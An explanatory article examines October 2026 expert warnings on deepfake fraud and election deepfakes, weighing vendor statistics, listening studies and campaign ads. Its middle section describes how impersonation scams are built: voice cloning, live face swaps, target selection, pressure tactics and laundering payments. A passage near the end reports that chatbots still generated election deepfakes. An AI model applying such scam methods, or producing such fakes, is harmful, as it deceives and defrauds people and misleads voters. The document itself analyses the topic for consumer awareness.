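# Security experts' October 2026 warnings on deepfake fraud against consumers and businesses

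## What did the CBS News report say?

On October 29, 2026, five days before the US midterm elections, CBS News published *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The experts warned about deepfakes made to sway voters and about those criminals use to pose as someone the victim trusts and ask for money. The reporter, Megan Cerullo, covers consumer spending, personal finance and small business for MoneyWatch, the network's money section.

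Cerullo wrote that advances in AI have made deepfakes "a cinch" to create, raising concerns that "bad actors" could bombard people with realistic scams and spread disinformation. Security experts told the network that deepfakes with the voices and likenesses of celebrities or political candidates can deceive the public. The article also cites a figure from the security company Doppel, which estimates that fewer than 10% of people can tell when a voice recording is a deepfake.

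Some of these claims are stronger than others. The claim that deepfakes are easy to make is about the present, and anyone can check it. Cerullo writes that criminals *could* cause a flood of scams, which leaves open how far it has already come. A fake celebrity can surely deceive people, but that would be true even if very few people lost money to one.

### Easy to make

Other sources agree that deepfakes have become easier to make. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, attributes the change to generative AI, which has considerably reduced the data, computing power and cost needed to make a realistic fake. Simple tools have also multiplied, so making one no longer takes much skill. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user in 2017.

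The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes two popular methods of video impersonation. In a lip-sync, the maker adds a new audio track to a genuine video of a person talking, and software redraws the mouth to match the new words. The audio can come from a human impressionist or from AI. A face-swap replaces one person's face with another's.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from audio recordings alone. Jessica Barker, who runs the security firm Cygenta with an ethical hacker known as Freaky Clown, said at a conference in Denver that 12 seconds of audio can be enough for a very convincing clone, and sometimes five. Page (2026), in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*, reported their remarks a week after the CBS News article. The two said attackers use cloned voices more often than fake video, which they tend to keep for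 specific, high-value targets. If they are right, most people are more likely to get a phone call from a cloned voice than to see a fake video, though the headline word "deepfakes" covers both.

### The names of the frauds

These frauds are older than deepfake technology. In an impersonation scam, a criminal poses as a person or organization the victim trusts, for example by calling and pretending to work at the victim's bank. Criminals can do this with or without AI. Impersonation scams are a form of social engineering, the practice of getting money, data or access by deceiving people instead of breaking into computers.

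Companies face a version called business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to get the company to send money. Security specialists also use the term for scams carried out through calls or video, such as when an employee makes a payment after a video meeting with a fake finance director.

A deepfake adds apparent proof of identity to any of these scams. People have had less reason to doubt a voice they know than an email from a stranger's address.

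### Doppel's interest in the matter

Doppel, founded in 2022, is in the business of selling protection against this problem. Doppel's *About us* gives its mission as protecting the world from social engineering attacks. For brands and executives, the company finds fake accounts and websites that imitate them and gets these taken offline. Doppel says the median time to do this is under ten hours. For employers, it stages mock attacks on their staff by voice, text message and messaging app, measures who is susceptible, and offers training based on the results. It has since added mock scam calls on Zoom.

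A finding that hardly anyone can recognize fake audio also helps Doppel make sales, though that doesn't make it wrong. Security companies see attacks that nobody else sees, so reporters have good reason to consult them. But the percentage measures only how well people recognize fake audio, not how many people criminals have reached or robbed, and its value depends on whom Doppel tested and which recordings it used.

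Doppel has mixed testing with marketing before. In October 2025, Townsend (2025) announced the company's "Phish or Fact" quiz, in which visitors tried to tell the real voices of Doppel's leadership team from deepfakes. In the same post, Townsend invited visitors to try Doppel's simulation product and wrote that deepfake fraud had caused more than $200 million in losses in the first quarter of 2025, a figure credited to the World Economic Forum. It is unclear whether the quiz is connected to the figure that Cerullo quoted.

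Doppel also advises people dealing with election scams in 2026 to check the source of a viral political post before sharing it, report deepfakes to the platform where they appear, and tell the county clerk or state election office about false information on polling places. It then promotes its own platform.

Comments from Doppel's leaders also support Cerullo's use of the word "bombard". According to an OpenAI customer story about Doppel, which built its product on OpenAI's models, attackers once had to craft each scam by hand but can now produce endless variants of fake web addresses, impersonation accounts and phishing kits (ready-made tools for tricking people out of their passwords) in seconds. "The ability to generate infinite persuasion at almost no cost changed everything," Rahul Madduluri, Doppel's co-founder and chief technology officer, told OpenAI.

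The economic reasoning is sound, because a criminal whose attempts cost almost nothing can profit even if nearly all of them fail. But the claim is weak evidence. It comes from a company that sells defenses, in promotional material from a company that sells AI. The attacks it describes are mostly websites and accounts, so it doesn't show that criminals are placing cloned-voice calls on the same scale.

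Much of what the press reports about deepfake fraud against companies comes from surveys published by vendors like Doppel, which sell products against the threat they measure. For instance, a month before Cerullo's article, *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered an index from Pindrop, a voice security company, in which only 10% of security teams reported purpose-built defenses.

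### "You question everything"

Cerullo also quoted a cybersecurity expert who focuses on political campaigns: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." CBS News used the quote as the article's summary, which appears with the headline when someone shares the link.

The expert was worried about people who stop believing what is true, a separate concern from scams, which make people believe something false. They may ignore a genuine fraud alert from their bank or dismiss a real recording of a candidate. Researchers had raised this concern before. AlgoSoc's account of political deepfakes describes them as a threat to knowledge in general because they erode trust in information of every kind. In September, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' concern that voters would begin to doubt what is real as AI-generated campaign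 ads spread.

A campaign specialist had plenty of examples to point to in the weeks before the November 3 vote. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that deepfake celebrities had been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, and that US intelligence attributed the campaign to Russia. Markovic's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026) reported that the FBI had warned of election scams that used candidates' cloned voices. IT Brew's *How IT pros secure political campaigns in an age of deepfakes* described election season as a busy time for cybercriminals and "hacktivists", hackers with a political cause.

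Cerullo's article links to a longer CBS News report on doubt, *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, which Ted Koppel presented on *Sunday Morning* on October 4. Koppel opened with the Tomahawk cruise missile that hit an elementary school in Iran in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that the missile could have been another country's. Iran then released video as evidence that the missile was American, and it mattered a great deal whether that video was real.

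Koppel's guest was Hany Farid, a leading expert on deepfakes and digital manipulation. According to CBS News' summary of the conversation, Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. This is one expert's estimate, and "fake" covers more than deepfakes. It can include old footage with a false caption or a photograph altered with ordinary editing software. Most fake content is also not an attempt to steal from anyone. The estimate therefore supports the campaign expert's remark about doubt, but it is very little evidence that criminals will flood consumers with scams.

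### How the warning traveled

The article soon reached readers in Turkey, where headlines put more emphasis on elections. Cerullo's headline mentioned consumers before voters, but the broadcaster TRT Haber put elections first in its own story on the subject, *Yapay zeka kaynaklı deepfake tehlikesi seçimleri ve tüketicileri tehdit ediyor* ("The danger of AI deepfakes threatens elections and consumers"). On October 31, the daily Sabah ran two sentences identical to TRT Haber's summary and credited the warning to CBS News. Its headline, *Yapay zekâ seçimleri tehdit ediyor* (2026), or "AI threatens elections", did not mention consumers.

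Sabah's version kept the point that experts see a serious threat both in elections and in fraud against individuals. But it named none of the experts and omitted Doppel's figure, so readers could not judge who was speaking or whether they had something to sell. The Turkish accounts also used stronger language. Cerullo had written of "hyper-realistic" scams, while they described deepfakes as impossible to tell from the real thing. That goes further than even Doppel's figure of "fewer than 10%", which implies that some people can tell the difference.

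## How does a deepfake impersonation scam work?

Making the deepfake is only one step in an impersonation scam. The criminal first has to choose a victim and someone the victim trusts, then find recordings of that person. Once the fake is ready, the criminal has to contact the victim, get them to act before they check, and move the money where the bank can't recover it.

### Choosing whom to imitate

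In the best-known version, the scammer impersonates a relative. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026) describes a frantic phone call that seems to come from a loved one, who claims to have been arrested or kidnapped and to need money urgently. The criminal first has to research who is related to whom and find a recording of the right person.

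Imitating a celebrity takes less research and can reach far more people. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes AI-generated content claiming that Martin Lewis, a British financial expert, was under arrest for encouraging followers to use a cryptocurrency trading platform. The researchers judged that it could defraud people who trust Lewis. According to IBM's *Weaponizing reality*, most targets of deepfakes are public figures, largely because so many recordings of them are online.

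Criminals also imitate people with a much smaller following. David Amron, a surgeon in Beverly Hills, found a Facebook video that seemed to show him selling a $50 "miracle" cream for lipedema, the painful condition he specializes in. Some of his patients bought it, according to *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* from AARP, the American organization for older people.

In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud, to steal again from people who had already lost money. *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, describes a fake video of a senior FBI leader that sends viewers to a copy of the center's website. The copy asks for contact details, the type of scam and the estimated loss, then issues a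 reference number. From the answers, the criminals learn how to reach victims and what has worked on them before.

### Making the voice and the face

Scammers often make deepfakes from public material. A few seconds of speech from a social media video may be enough to clone a voice, and a profile photo may be enough to imitate a face. Page reports that criminals targeting companies can use AI to research employees and collect their LinkedIn profiles.

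A voice-cloning program needs only a short audio sample because its model has already learned from many other speakers how speech works. From the sample, it calculates a numerical description of the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch, tone and accent. Because this description is separate from the words in the sample, the program can combine it with any text the criminal types to generate a recording in the same voice. Other programs start from the criminal's own speech and change the voice while keeping the words and timing. SiliconANGLE's *Deepfakes and malware* (2026) reported in April that real-time voice changers were freely available.

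Live face replacement also starts from two inputs, the criminal's face on camera and an image of the person to imitate. For each frame of video, the software detects the criminal's head position, expression and mouth shape. It then generates the other person's face to match, lays it over the criminal's own, and sends the result to the video call as if it came straight from the camera. SC Media's *Emerging threat from deepfakes leads to cybersecurity arms race* describes demonstrations in which Dominic Forrest, who gives educational talks on the subject, does this with a single image from someone's LinkedIn profile.

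### Recorded and live fakes

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes criminals who make short audio clips imitating a relative in a crisis, and others who use fake video in live chats to pose as executives or police officers. A recorded clip can't respond to the victim, so it suits a voicemail or an advertisement. In a phone call, the criminal has to keep the clip short or have someone else take over, perhaps posing as a lawyer or kidnapper.

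With a live fake, the criminal can respond to whatever the victim asks. A person can speak using the fake voice and face, but software can now hold a conversation too. Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive, told AARP about applying for a $300,000-a-year job that didn't exist. O'Brien had a text interview, then a 30-minute phone interview with what O'Brien concluded was a bot. "I kept looking for mistakes, but there were none," O'Brien said. O'Brien could have been wrong about the bot, since a person using a voice changer might have sounded much the same. O'Brien finally became suspicious because the job offer came so quickly.

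Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of Pindrop, told AARP about a West African scam call center that Pindrop's staff had listened in on for years. In 2024, AI-generated voices replaced those of 12 employees. Pindrop sells protection against such calls, but its account is based on direct observation. It also suggests that AI voices can save criminals wages even when they don't imitate a specific person.

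### Contact, pressure and payment

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which criminals have posed as senior US officials since at least 2023. Their targets include the officials' relatives and acquaintances. The criminals send a text or an AI-generated voice message, chat briefly about a subject the victim knows well, and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted messaging app. There they may offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board.

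Scammers may ask for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer to a foreign bank or an introduction to someone the victim knows. Some ask for an authentication code that gives them access to the victim's contact list, which they can use to find new victims.

When the scam starts with a deepfake advertisement, the victim contacts the scammer first. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, which has studied deepfake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, told AARP that some of these ads urge viewers to call a number. The criminals know that older Americans are wary of typing personal information online but may trust a phone call more.

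Criminals often send a text message first to prepare the victim for a call. Page cites a 2026 Verizon report in which fake texts combined with voice calls had a success rate 40% higher than traditional email phishing. This advantage of the phone over email doesn't depend on a cloned voice.

Once the victim is listening, the criminal tries to keep them from stopping to think. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, reviews earlier research finding that authority and urgency make people more likely to comply, and that a live conversation leaves them less time to reflect. The criminal often also gives a reason for secrecy, such as a confidential company deal, which discourages the victim from asking a colleague or relative who might recognize the scam.

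The last step is payment. The FBI's warnings mention overseas wires, gift cards and cryptocurrency, and payments made in these ways are hard to get back. The sums can be very large. McConvey (2026) reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that the Italian bank Fideuram lost €95 million to AI impersonation.

To receive bank transfers, criminals also need accounts that don't lead back to them. *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026), from the fraud-prevention vendor LexisNexis Risk Solutions, lists ready-made bank accounts and "fraud for beginners" tutorials among the goods on sale in criminal marketplaces. Criminals can also use a deepfaked face to get past the identity check when opening an account.

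### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who researches deepfakes, argued in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". He wrote that a few seconds of audio were now enough to make a convincing clone, with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing noise, and that the flaws that used to give synthetic voices away had largely disappeared.

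According to Lyu, newer video models separate a person's identity from their movements, so one person's movements can animate another person's face. These models also avoid the flicker and distortion around the eyes and jaw that used to expose fakes. For 2026, Lyu expected a shift from recorded clips to fakes that react to people in real time.

"Threshold" is Lyu's own term, and the essay doesn't include a test for it. Lyu's claim is mainly about nonexperts in everyday conditions, such as a low-resolution video call, though Lyu says even institutions sometimes can't tell real from fake. Scams happen in those conditions, so the qualification doesn't make the claim much less worrying. Lyu concludes that protection will have to come from technical tools, such as the one Lyu's lab makes, instead of human judgment.

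The essay's figures on scale are weaker. Lyu writes that some major retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, but doesn't name them, and an AI-generated voice isn't necessarily a clone of a real person's. Lyu also repeats an estimate from the security firm DeepStrike that online deepfakes grew from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". But a 16-fold rise over two years averages 300% a year, so the 900% figure could be right only if nearly all the growth came in the second year.

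Several sources agree that cloning a voice now takes very little audio, though they differ on how little. Balasubramaniyan told AARP that it had taken 20 hours of recordings eight years earlier and now took three seconds. Equipment has also become less of an obstacle. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, a speaker named Zror demonstrated a live fake of a face and voice. IT Brew (2023) wrote that anyone could repeat it with patience, a few samples and a powerful graphics card or server. By the end of 2025, some deepfake services were free, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* by Ciancaglini and Sancho, researchers at the security company Trend Micro.

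### Deepfakes for sale

Criminals can pay someone else to make a deepfake, an arrangement that security companies call deepfake-as-a-service. Biometric Update, citing the security company Group-IB, reported prices of $10 to $50 for a deepfake image service and $1,000 to $10,000 to rent face-swapping software. Recorded Future (2021) had already found people discussing such services on criminal forums.

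The press has often cited a 39% rise in dark-web discussion of these services. The number comes from NordStellar's *Deepfake-as-a-service discussions top all of 2025 in just 5 months* (2026), which counted posts on dark-web forums and in Telegram channels. Compare the Cloud's *Dark web deepfake-as-a-service posts up 39% in five months* (2026) reports 924 posts from January to May 2026, compared with 663 in all of 2025.

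TechRadar's *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations* (2026) wrongly says that the 663 posts came from the same months of 2025, which makes the increase look smaller than it was. The monthly average more than tripled, from about 55 posts to 185.

But the number of posts doesn't measure the number of attacks. A post could be an advertisement, a beginner's question or a complaint about a seller, and one seller could write dozens. NordStellar says its data show "discussion volume, not necessarily active services", though it adds that sustained high volume is a reliable sign of market activity.

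NordStellar's other figures give some reason to doubt that. Posts about phishing services fell by 24% in 2025, while the losses companies reported to the FBI from business email compromise rose by 11%. Deepfake services also made up only about 13% of the posts on crime services that NordStellar counted in early 2026. NordStellar sells dark-web monitoring, which its article recommends.

Ciancaglini and Sancho also work for a company that sells security products, and they describe an "explosive democratization" of deepfakes. Yet they forecast that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better."

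### The HYPR demonstration

In June 2026 the security company HYPR made a deepfake in front of a live online audience. Underhill (2026) covered the event in *Deepfakes Are Lowering the Barrier to Identity Fraud*. HYPR says the deepfake took five minutes to make on a laptop with a free tool, and that "trained eyes couldn't catch it." Its invitation to the event, *5 Minutes, 1 Laptop, A Deepfake You Won't Catch*, had already promised that trained eyes couldn't tell the difference. Neither page identifies the trained viewers or includes how many there were.

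HYPR, which sells identity checks to employers, followed the demonstration with a second event on defense, held with the deepfake detection company Reality Defender. In July, HYPR's director of product management, Anders (2026), looked back on both events in *Beyond Deepfake Detection* and introduced a new feature of the company's verification product.

The demonstration is still good evidence that the technical part has become quick and cheap, and it fits what Lyu and Forrest describe. But the presenters were specialists, and they didn't have to get money out of anyone. A criminal would also have to get the victim onto the call, know enough to sound like the right person, and have somewhere to send the money.

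### What the deepfake adds

Many impersonation scams don't need deepfakes. In the FBI's account of the fake officials, the first contact was usually an ordinary text message. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites research by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls even while expressing suspicion, so a more convincing voice may not determine whether a scam succeeds.

Few people know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a criminal who claims to work there has no particular voice to clone. A Microsoft study that AARP describes found that half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 were impostor schemes. The impostor posed as a business or government agency in 20,400 of them and as a family member in 700. Helpline reports aren't a representative sample of fraud, but the gap is wide enough that a scam using a cloned grandchild's voice is probably not the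 typical case.

A deepfake helps a scammer most when the victim knows the person being impersonated and would otherwise have doubts. It can also help a scammer pose as someone the victim has never met. The FBI describes criminals who send a video to "prove" that an online contact is a real person, so a victim who sensibly checks can still be deceived.

In the same Microsoft study, scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. That figure could be too high, because people who hear more about AI are quicker to suspect it, or too low, because victims can't report a fake they never noticed. To measure how much deepfakes add to financial losses, researchers would have to compare similar scams with and without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that criminals have used voice clones and deepfakes to pose as executives and relatives,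 but says that comprehensive analysis is lacking, partly because embarrassed victims are reluctant to report the scams.

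## Can people recognize a deepfake?

In controlled experiments, people have done better at recognizing fake voices than Doppel's figure of "fewer than 10%" suggests, but not well enough to protect themselves by listening carefully. They caught about 71% of the fakes in the largest listening study and did little better than guessing in a test of recent voice clones. They also mistook many genuine recordings for fakes, an error that Doppel's figure doesn't include.

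### Where the 10% comes from

There seems to be no public account of how Doppel arrived at the figure CBS News quoted, so it is unclear whom the company tested, which recordings it played, and what counted as recognizing a fake.

The 10% figure may come from Doppel's *Phish or Fact* quiz, which has only five recordings. The quiz page doesn't include past players' results, and Townsend gave none when announcing the quiz. If the figure did come from the quiz, the people tested were visitors to a security company's website, who may differ a lot from the public.

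Doppel published one score. Bobby Ford, its chief strategy and experience officer, expected to do well but got one out of five, although the voices belonged to colleagues and, in one clip, to Ford himself. The video is good advertising but weak evidence, because someone guessing by coin toss would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

### People who pass and clips judged correctly

A company can summarize a test of how well people recognize deepfakes as the share of people who pass or the share of clips they judge correctly, and the two numbers can be very far apart.

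Researchers at University College London found in 2023 that listeners caught 73% of fakes. If listeners with that catch rate took a test of eight equally hard fakes, about 8% (0.73^8) would catch all eight and about 63% would catch at least six. The same performance could therefore be accurately reported as 73% of fakes caught, or as 8% or 63% of people passing, depending on the pass mark.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a review by Diel and colleagues of 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. Average accuracy was 62% for audio and 55.5% across all kinds of deepfake, compared with about 50% for guessing. Someone who is right about 62% of clips has a 9% chance of getting all five right in a five-clip quiz. Doppel's "fewer than 10%" would be an ordinary result if the company counted only perfect scores, but that is a guess about how it scored the quiz.

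The figure could also mean that people catch fewer than 10% of the fakes they hear, which would be much worse. Random guessing would catch half, so a result that low is plausible mainly if the listeners didn't know that any of the recordings might be fake.

CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Deepfake Scams Hit 1 in 15 Australians* (2026) that about one in four people cannot spot a deepfake, which would mean that three in four can. This conflicts with Doppel's figure but is too poorly sourced to set against it. CaraComp credits a review of 19 studies covering 24,000 people, but doesn't name the paper or its authors and links only to an article in The Conversation. Reviews like this also usually average the accuracy of many judgments instead of sorting people into those who can spot a deepfake and those who can't.

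### Experiments with older fakes

The 73% figure comes from *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), a study of 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. The researchers made the fakes with a text-to-speech program trained on recordings of one woman in each language. The clips lasted 2 to 11 seconds and contained generic sentences, so that listeners had only the sound to judge by.

About half of the participants heard 20 clips one at a time and labelled each as real or fake. They correctly identified 73% of the fakes, but they also labelled 32% of the genuine recordings as fake. The paper's abstract gives only the first figure, which means little without the second, because a listener who called every clip fake would catch 100% of the fakes.

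The other participants heard pairs of clips in which the real woman and the program spoke the same sentence. They picked out the fake 86% of the time. Comparing the clips helped, but people who answer the phone don't have a genuine recording of the caller saying the same words.

Training helped only slightly. Before the test, Mai and colleagues played five known fakes to half of the participants, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by less than four percentage points. Replaying a clip or spending longer on the task didn't help. Listeners gave much the same reasons for their answers, such as pauses, tone and intonation, whether they were right or wrong.

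Groups did far better than individuals. When the researchers averaged everyone's answers for each clip, the averages identified fakes almost as well as the best detection software in the study. This might help a newsroom that has time to ask many people about a recording, but usually only one person hears a scam call.

People judging political speeches had an additional clue, because they could also consider whether the politician would say such a thing. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five randomized experiments in which 2,215 participants tried to tell real speeches from fabricated ones. The same deepfakes were harder to recognize with a synthetic voice than with a voice actor. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), participants in this research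 judged worst when they had only the text. Sound and pictures therefore do contain useful clues.

Both experiments used deepfake technology that is now outdated. Mai and colleagues acknowledged that they made their fakes with an older method, and they expected newer fakes to be harder to detect.

### Tests with newer voices

Hany Farid, the deepfake expert whom Ted Koppel interviewed for CBS News, helped run a more recent series of tests, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). When participants compared a clone with the real person's voice, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time.

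The first result matters more for scams where the criminal imitates a relative or a boss. Someone who gets a call that sounds like their daughter is more likely to wonder whether it is really her than whether a computer made the sound. A clone that sounds like the right person can succeed even if the speech is a little odd, since fear or a bad line would explain the oddness.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether people judge AI voices to be human more often than real voices, as earlier research had found with AI-generated faces. As the title indicates, voice clones hadn't reached that point. PYMNTS's *Scientists Say AI Voices Now Match Humans* reports that participants judged 80 samples, mistaking 58% of clones for real voices and recognizing 62% of human voices as real.

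Listeners called 42% of the cloned voices fake, but also 38% of the real ones. Randomly calling two in five clips fake would have been almost as accurate. PYMNTS describes the clones as "indistinguishable" from genuine voices, which is only a slight exaggeration.

Müller and Choong's study is much larger and its results are less bleak. They put a listening game online and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players. Each round played one clip, which was equally likely to be real or fake, and then revealed the answer. The fakes came from 138 speech programs, old and new. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly below the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021.

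Although the average was stable, players' accuracy varied with the program that made the fake. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are also among the easiest for a criminal to use, but about 75% of those from one older family of programs. The game also showed difficult fakes more often than easy ones, so the average would probably have been higher with an even mix. Müller works for both Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC.

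The bigger change was in how often players recognized genuine recordings, which fell from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1% in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of everything, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. This fits the campaign expert's remark to CBS News about questioning everything.

The result isn't conclusive, though. Some of the genuine clips in the new game came from collections published after 2021, so the recordings themselves may have been harder to judge. The players were also volunteers, and the authors can't tell how many had played before.

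Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives a rough measure of how well listeners can tell real voices from fake ones, since guessing scores zero. Mai and colleagues' listeners scored 41 points in 2023. Müller and Choong's players scored 35 overall and about 25 on commercial voices, while Lavan and colleagues' participants scored 4. The studies used different recordings and listeners, so the scores don't establish a steady decline. But they do suggest that good modern clones are considerably harder to recognize than the older fakes behind the 73%.

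Practice helps a little when people find out whether they were right. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among players who had gone past 15 rounds, and it leveled off after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from better players staying in the game longer. Age and native language made little difference, but people who rated themselves as computer experts scored about four points higher than everyone else.

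### Why most alarms would be false

About half of the recordings in these experiments were fake. The share is surely far smaller on an ordinary person's phone, so a suspicion that a recording is fake is more likely to be wrong there than in the experiments.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls use a fake voice, an invented number that is probably much too high for most people. A listener who catches 73% of the fakes and wrongly flags 27% of the genuine calls would raise about 7 correct alarms and 267 false ones, and would miss about 3 fakes. Fewer than 3% of the flagged calls would be fake. The 32% false alarm rate that Mai and colleagues measured would produce 319 false alarms, and only about 2% of the flagged calls would be fake.

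In the experiment, 69% of the clips that listeners called fake really were. The listener in the example is just as good at catching fakes but hears far fewer of them.

Groh and colleagues varied the proportion of fakes in their experiments and found no statistically significant effect on how well people told fake speeches from real ones. So when fakes are rare, people may not become worse judges, but anything they call fake is still much less likely to be fake.

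People would not keep treating more than a quarter of their calls as fraud. After a few embarrassing conversations with real relatives, most would become less suspicious and would then miss more fakes. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads someone to call the person back on a number they already have, but it can be harmful if it leads them to ignore a genuine warning from their bank.

### How a frightening call differs

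Participants in a listening test know that some voices are fake and can concentrate on the sound. They can often replay a clip, and nothing bad happens if they are wrong. Someone whose son seems to be calling from a police station has no such warning and is thinking about their son. Mai and colleagues noted that their participants were probably more attentive than people are in everyday life, which may have helped them catch fakes but also made them doubt genuine clips.

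However, listeners have some advantages on real calls. A parent knows a child's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, and can ask questions that a criminal may not be able to answer. Most experiments leave out these advantages, so their detection rates could be too low for some calls and too high for others.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested people in conditions a little closer to a real scam. Its 22 participants heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the start of a scam call about a bank account, taxes, a lottery or a prize. Two people and two synthetic voices read the same scripts, which included "um" and "uh", in calm and urgent tones.

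The participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They often treated pauses and filler words as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written these into the scripts for every voice. Many were fairly confident when they were wrong. The exact score is unreliable because the study had so few listeners and only four voices, and the synthetic voices didn't imitate anyone the participants knew. But the study shows how easily the usual clues can mislead people.

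None of these experiments measured whether people would hand over money. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking 4,100 US adults how they would respond to scam calls, presented as recordings or transcripts. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply. For calls supposedly from a relative in distress, the share was 36%.

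These survey answers include some from people who were merely unsure, and people may behave differently when they are frightened. Still, even in the most effective scenario, nearly two-thirds of participants said they wouldn't do what the caller asked, so many people who can't recognize a fake voice may still refuse a strange request for money.

Heiding and colleagues also found that how persuasive the caller seemed best predicted whether participants would comply. This supports the earlier research in which people went along with scam calls despite their suspicions.

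## How are election deepfakes and fraud connected?

Election deepfakes and fraud clearly share tools, since software that clones a candidate's voice can clone a grandchild's just as easily. An election also gives scammers a pretext for contacting people and asking for money. There is good evidence that election-themed scams exist but very little on how common they are. Finally, the more fakes people see, the more likely they are to doubt a genuine message from a candidate, an election office or their bank, though this effect is the hardest of the three connections to measure.

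### The same tools

During the 2024 campaign, a robocall with a deepfake of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. Prosecutors charged a Democratic consultant, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the phone company that carried the calls $1 million. Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI generated voice scams impersonating government officials* discusses the case alongside voice-clone fraud. A scammer could have used the same method to ask for donations.

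The purpose of a fake is sometimes unclear. CyberScoop reports that the FBI attributes the cloned voices of senior US officials to "unknown actors" who want either sensitive information or money.

Ordinary chatbots can make political fakes too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested whether popular chatbots would generate images with false election claims. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, found the results worrying. Most of the chatbots also failed to identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even fakes they had made themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot if a suspicious clip about a candidate or an investment is real may therefore get a wrong answer.

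Still, a rise in political deepfakes is poor evidence of a rise in scams. Campaigns and criminals can use the same tools, but counting political deepfakes doesn't show how often criminals use those tools for fraud.

### Deepfakes that seek votes

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. MeriTalk (2026) describes an ad from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee in which an AI version of Talarico recited his old social media posts. By early September, Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, had released a realistic ad of the same kind. According to Walker, it drew on real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, but changed some of the wording and omitted some context.

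Another Paxton ad showed a wholly invented scene of Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders (Rahmanan, 2026, *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*). Talarico replied with an ad set in a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) also describes a Talarico ad labeled "Made by humans, not AI."

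The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent over $137 million on ads generated or enhanced by AI, up from $50,000 in 2024 (Shuham). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total after the election and reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026) reported that most of the 220-plus ads Wesleyan had found by mid-October didn't disclose their use of AI. But not all AI ads are deepfakes meant to fool people. For example, one shows an artificial Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat, turning up uninvited at a birthday party and eating the leftover cake.

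These ads differ from scams in visibility as well as purpose. Paxton released them openly and wanted as many people as possible to see them, which gave Talarico the chance to answer. A scammer hides who is calling and hopes only the victim hears the fake. An attack ad can also work on people who know it is artificial. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Walker that viewers may still feel worse about a politician after watching a fake of them behaving badly. A scam is much less likely to work once the victim knows the voice is fake.

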